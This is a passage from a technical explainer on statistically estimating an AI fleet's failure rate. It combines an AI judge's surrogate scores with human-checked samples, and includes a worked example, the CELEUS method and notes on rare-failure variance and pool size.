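The auditor can also combine calibration and testing in one procedure, with the person checking some sessions as the audit goes on. *CELEUS* (2026) is a method of this kind for estimating a model's average score on a fixed pool of examples. A cheap surrogate, which in a fleet audit would be the AI judge, scores the whole pool beforehand. In each round, the auditor selects one example at random, with probabilities of the auditor's choosing, and obtains its true score. The estimate from the first round is

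average surrogate score + (true score − surrogate score) / (N × probability of selecting that example),

where N is the size of the pool. In later rounds, true scores replace surrogate scores for the examples already checked.

For example, suppose the pool has 1,000 sessions and the judge flags 11, of which one is a real failure and ten are clean. The judge misses no failures, so the true rate is 0.1%, but the average surrogate score is 1.1%. The auditor picks a flagged session half the time, so each flagged session has a 0.5/11 chance of being picked. If the picked session is flagged but clean, the correction is −1/(1,000 × 0.5/11), or −2.2 percentage points. Picking any other session gives a correction of zero. The average correction is therefore 0.5 × (10/11) × −2.2, or −1.0 point, which brings the estimate to 0.1% on average.

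The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the auditor knows the selection probabilities exactly. A bad judge makes the corrections larger and more variable, so the audit takes longer, but the error limits still hold. The method bets on these estimates to build a confidence sequence. In experiments on language models, it needed 54% to 62% fewer true scores than earlier methods to reach the same precision. Some of that saving came from surrogates with only 7 to 8 billion parameters, which reduced the number of true scores needed by 10% to 23% compared with the same method without a surrogate.

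Rare failures are harder for this method. In the example, each unflagged session has only a 0.5/989 chance of being selected, so finding a missed failure would add 198 percentage points to that round's estimate. Bets must be small enough to withstand such a jump, which makes evidence accumulate slowly. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) analyses this trade-off for an evaluator who uses older models' results to decide which questions to ask a new one. If the least likely question is a tenth as likely to be chosen as it would be under uniform sampling, the largest permitted bet can shrink almost tenfold. In the paper's experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

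A confidence sequence for the pool's failure rate also doesn't automatically cover the rate across all the sessions the fleet will handle. *CELEUS* widens the range to account for the difference, but it uses a general bound that doesn't take advantage of how little rare failures vary. The pool would need about 148,000 sessions to keep this extra margin below 0.45 percentage points, half the gap between the two rates in the running example, with a 0.5% chance of error. The judge would have to score all of those sessions, though the person would not. An auditor who only wants to know how often the fleet failed last week can use that week's sessions as the pool and omit the margin.
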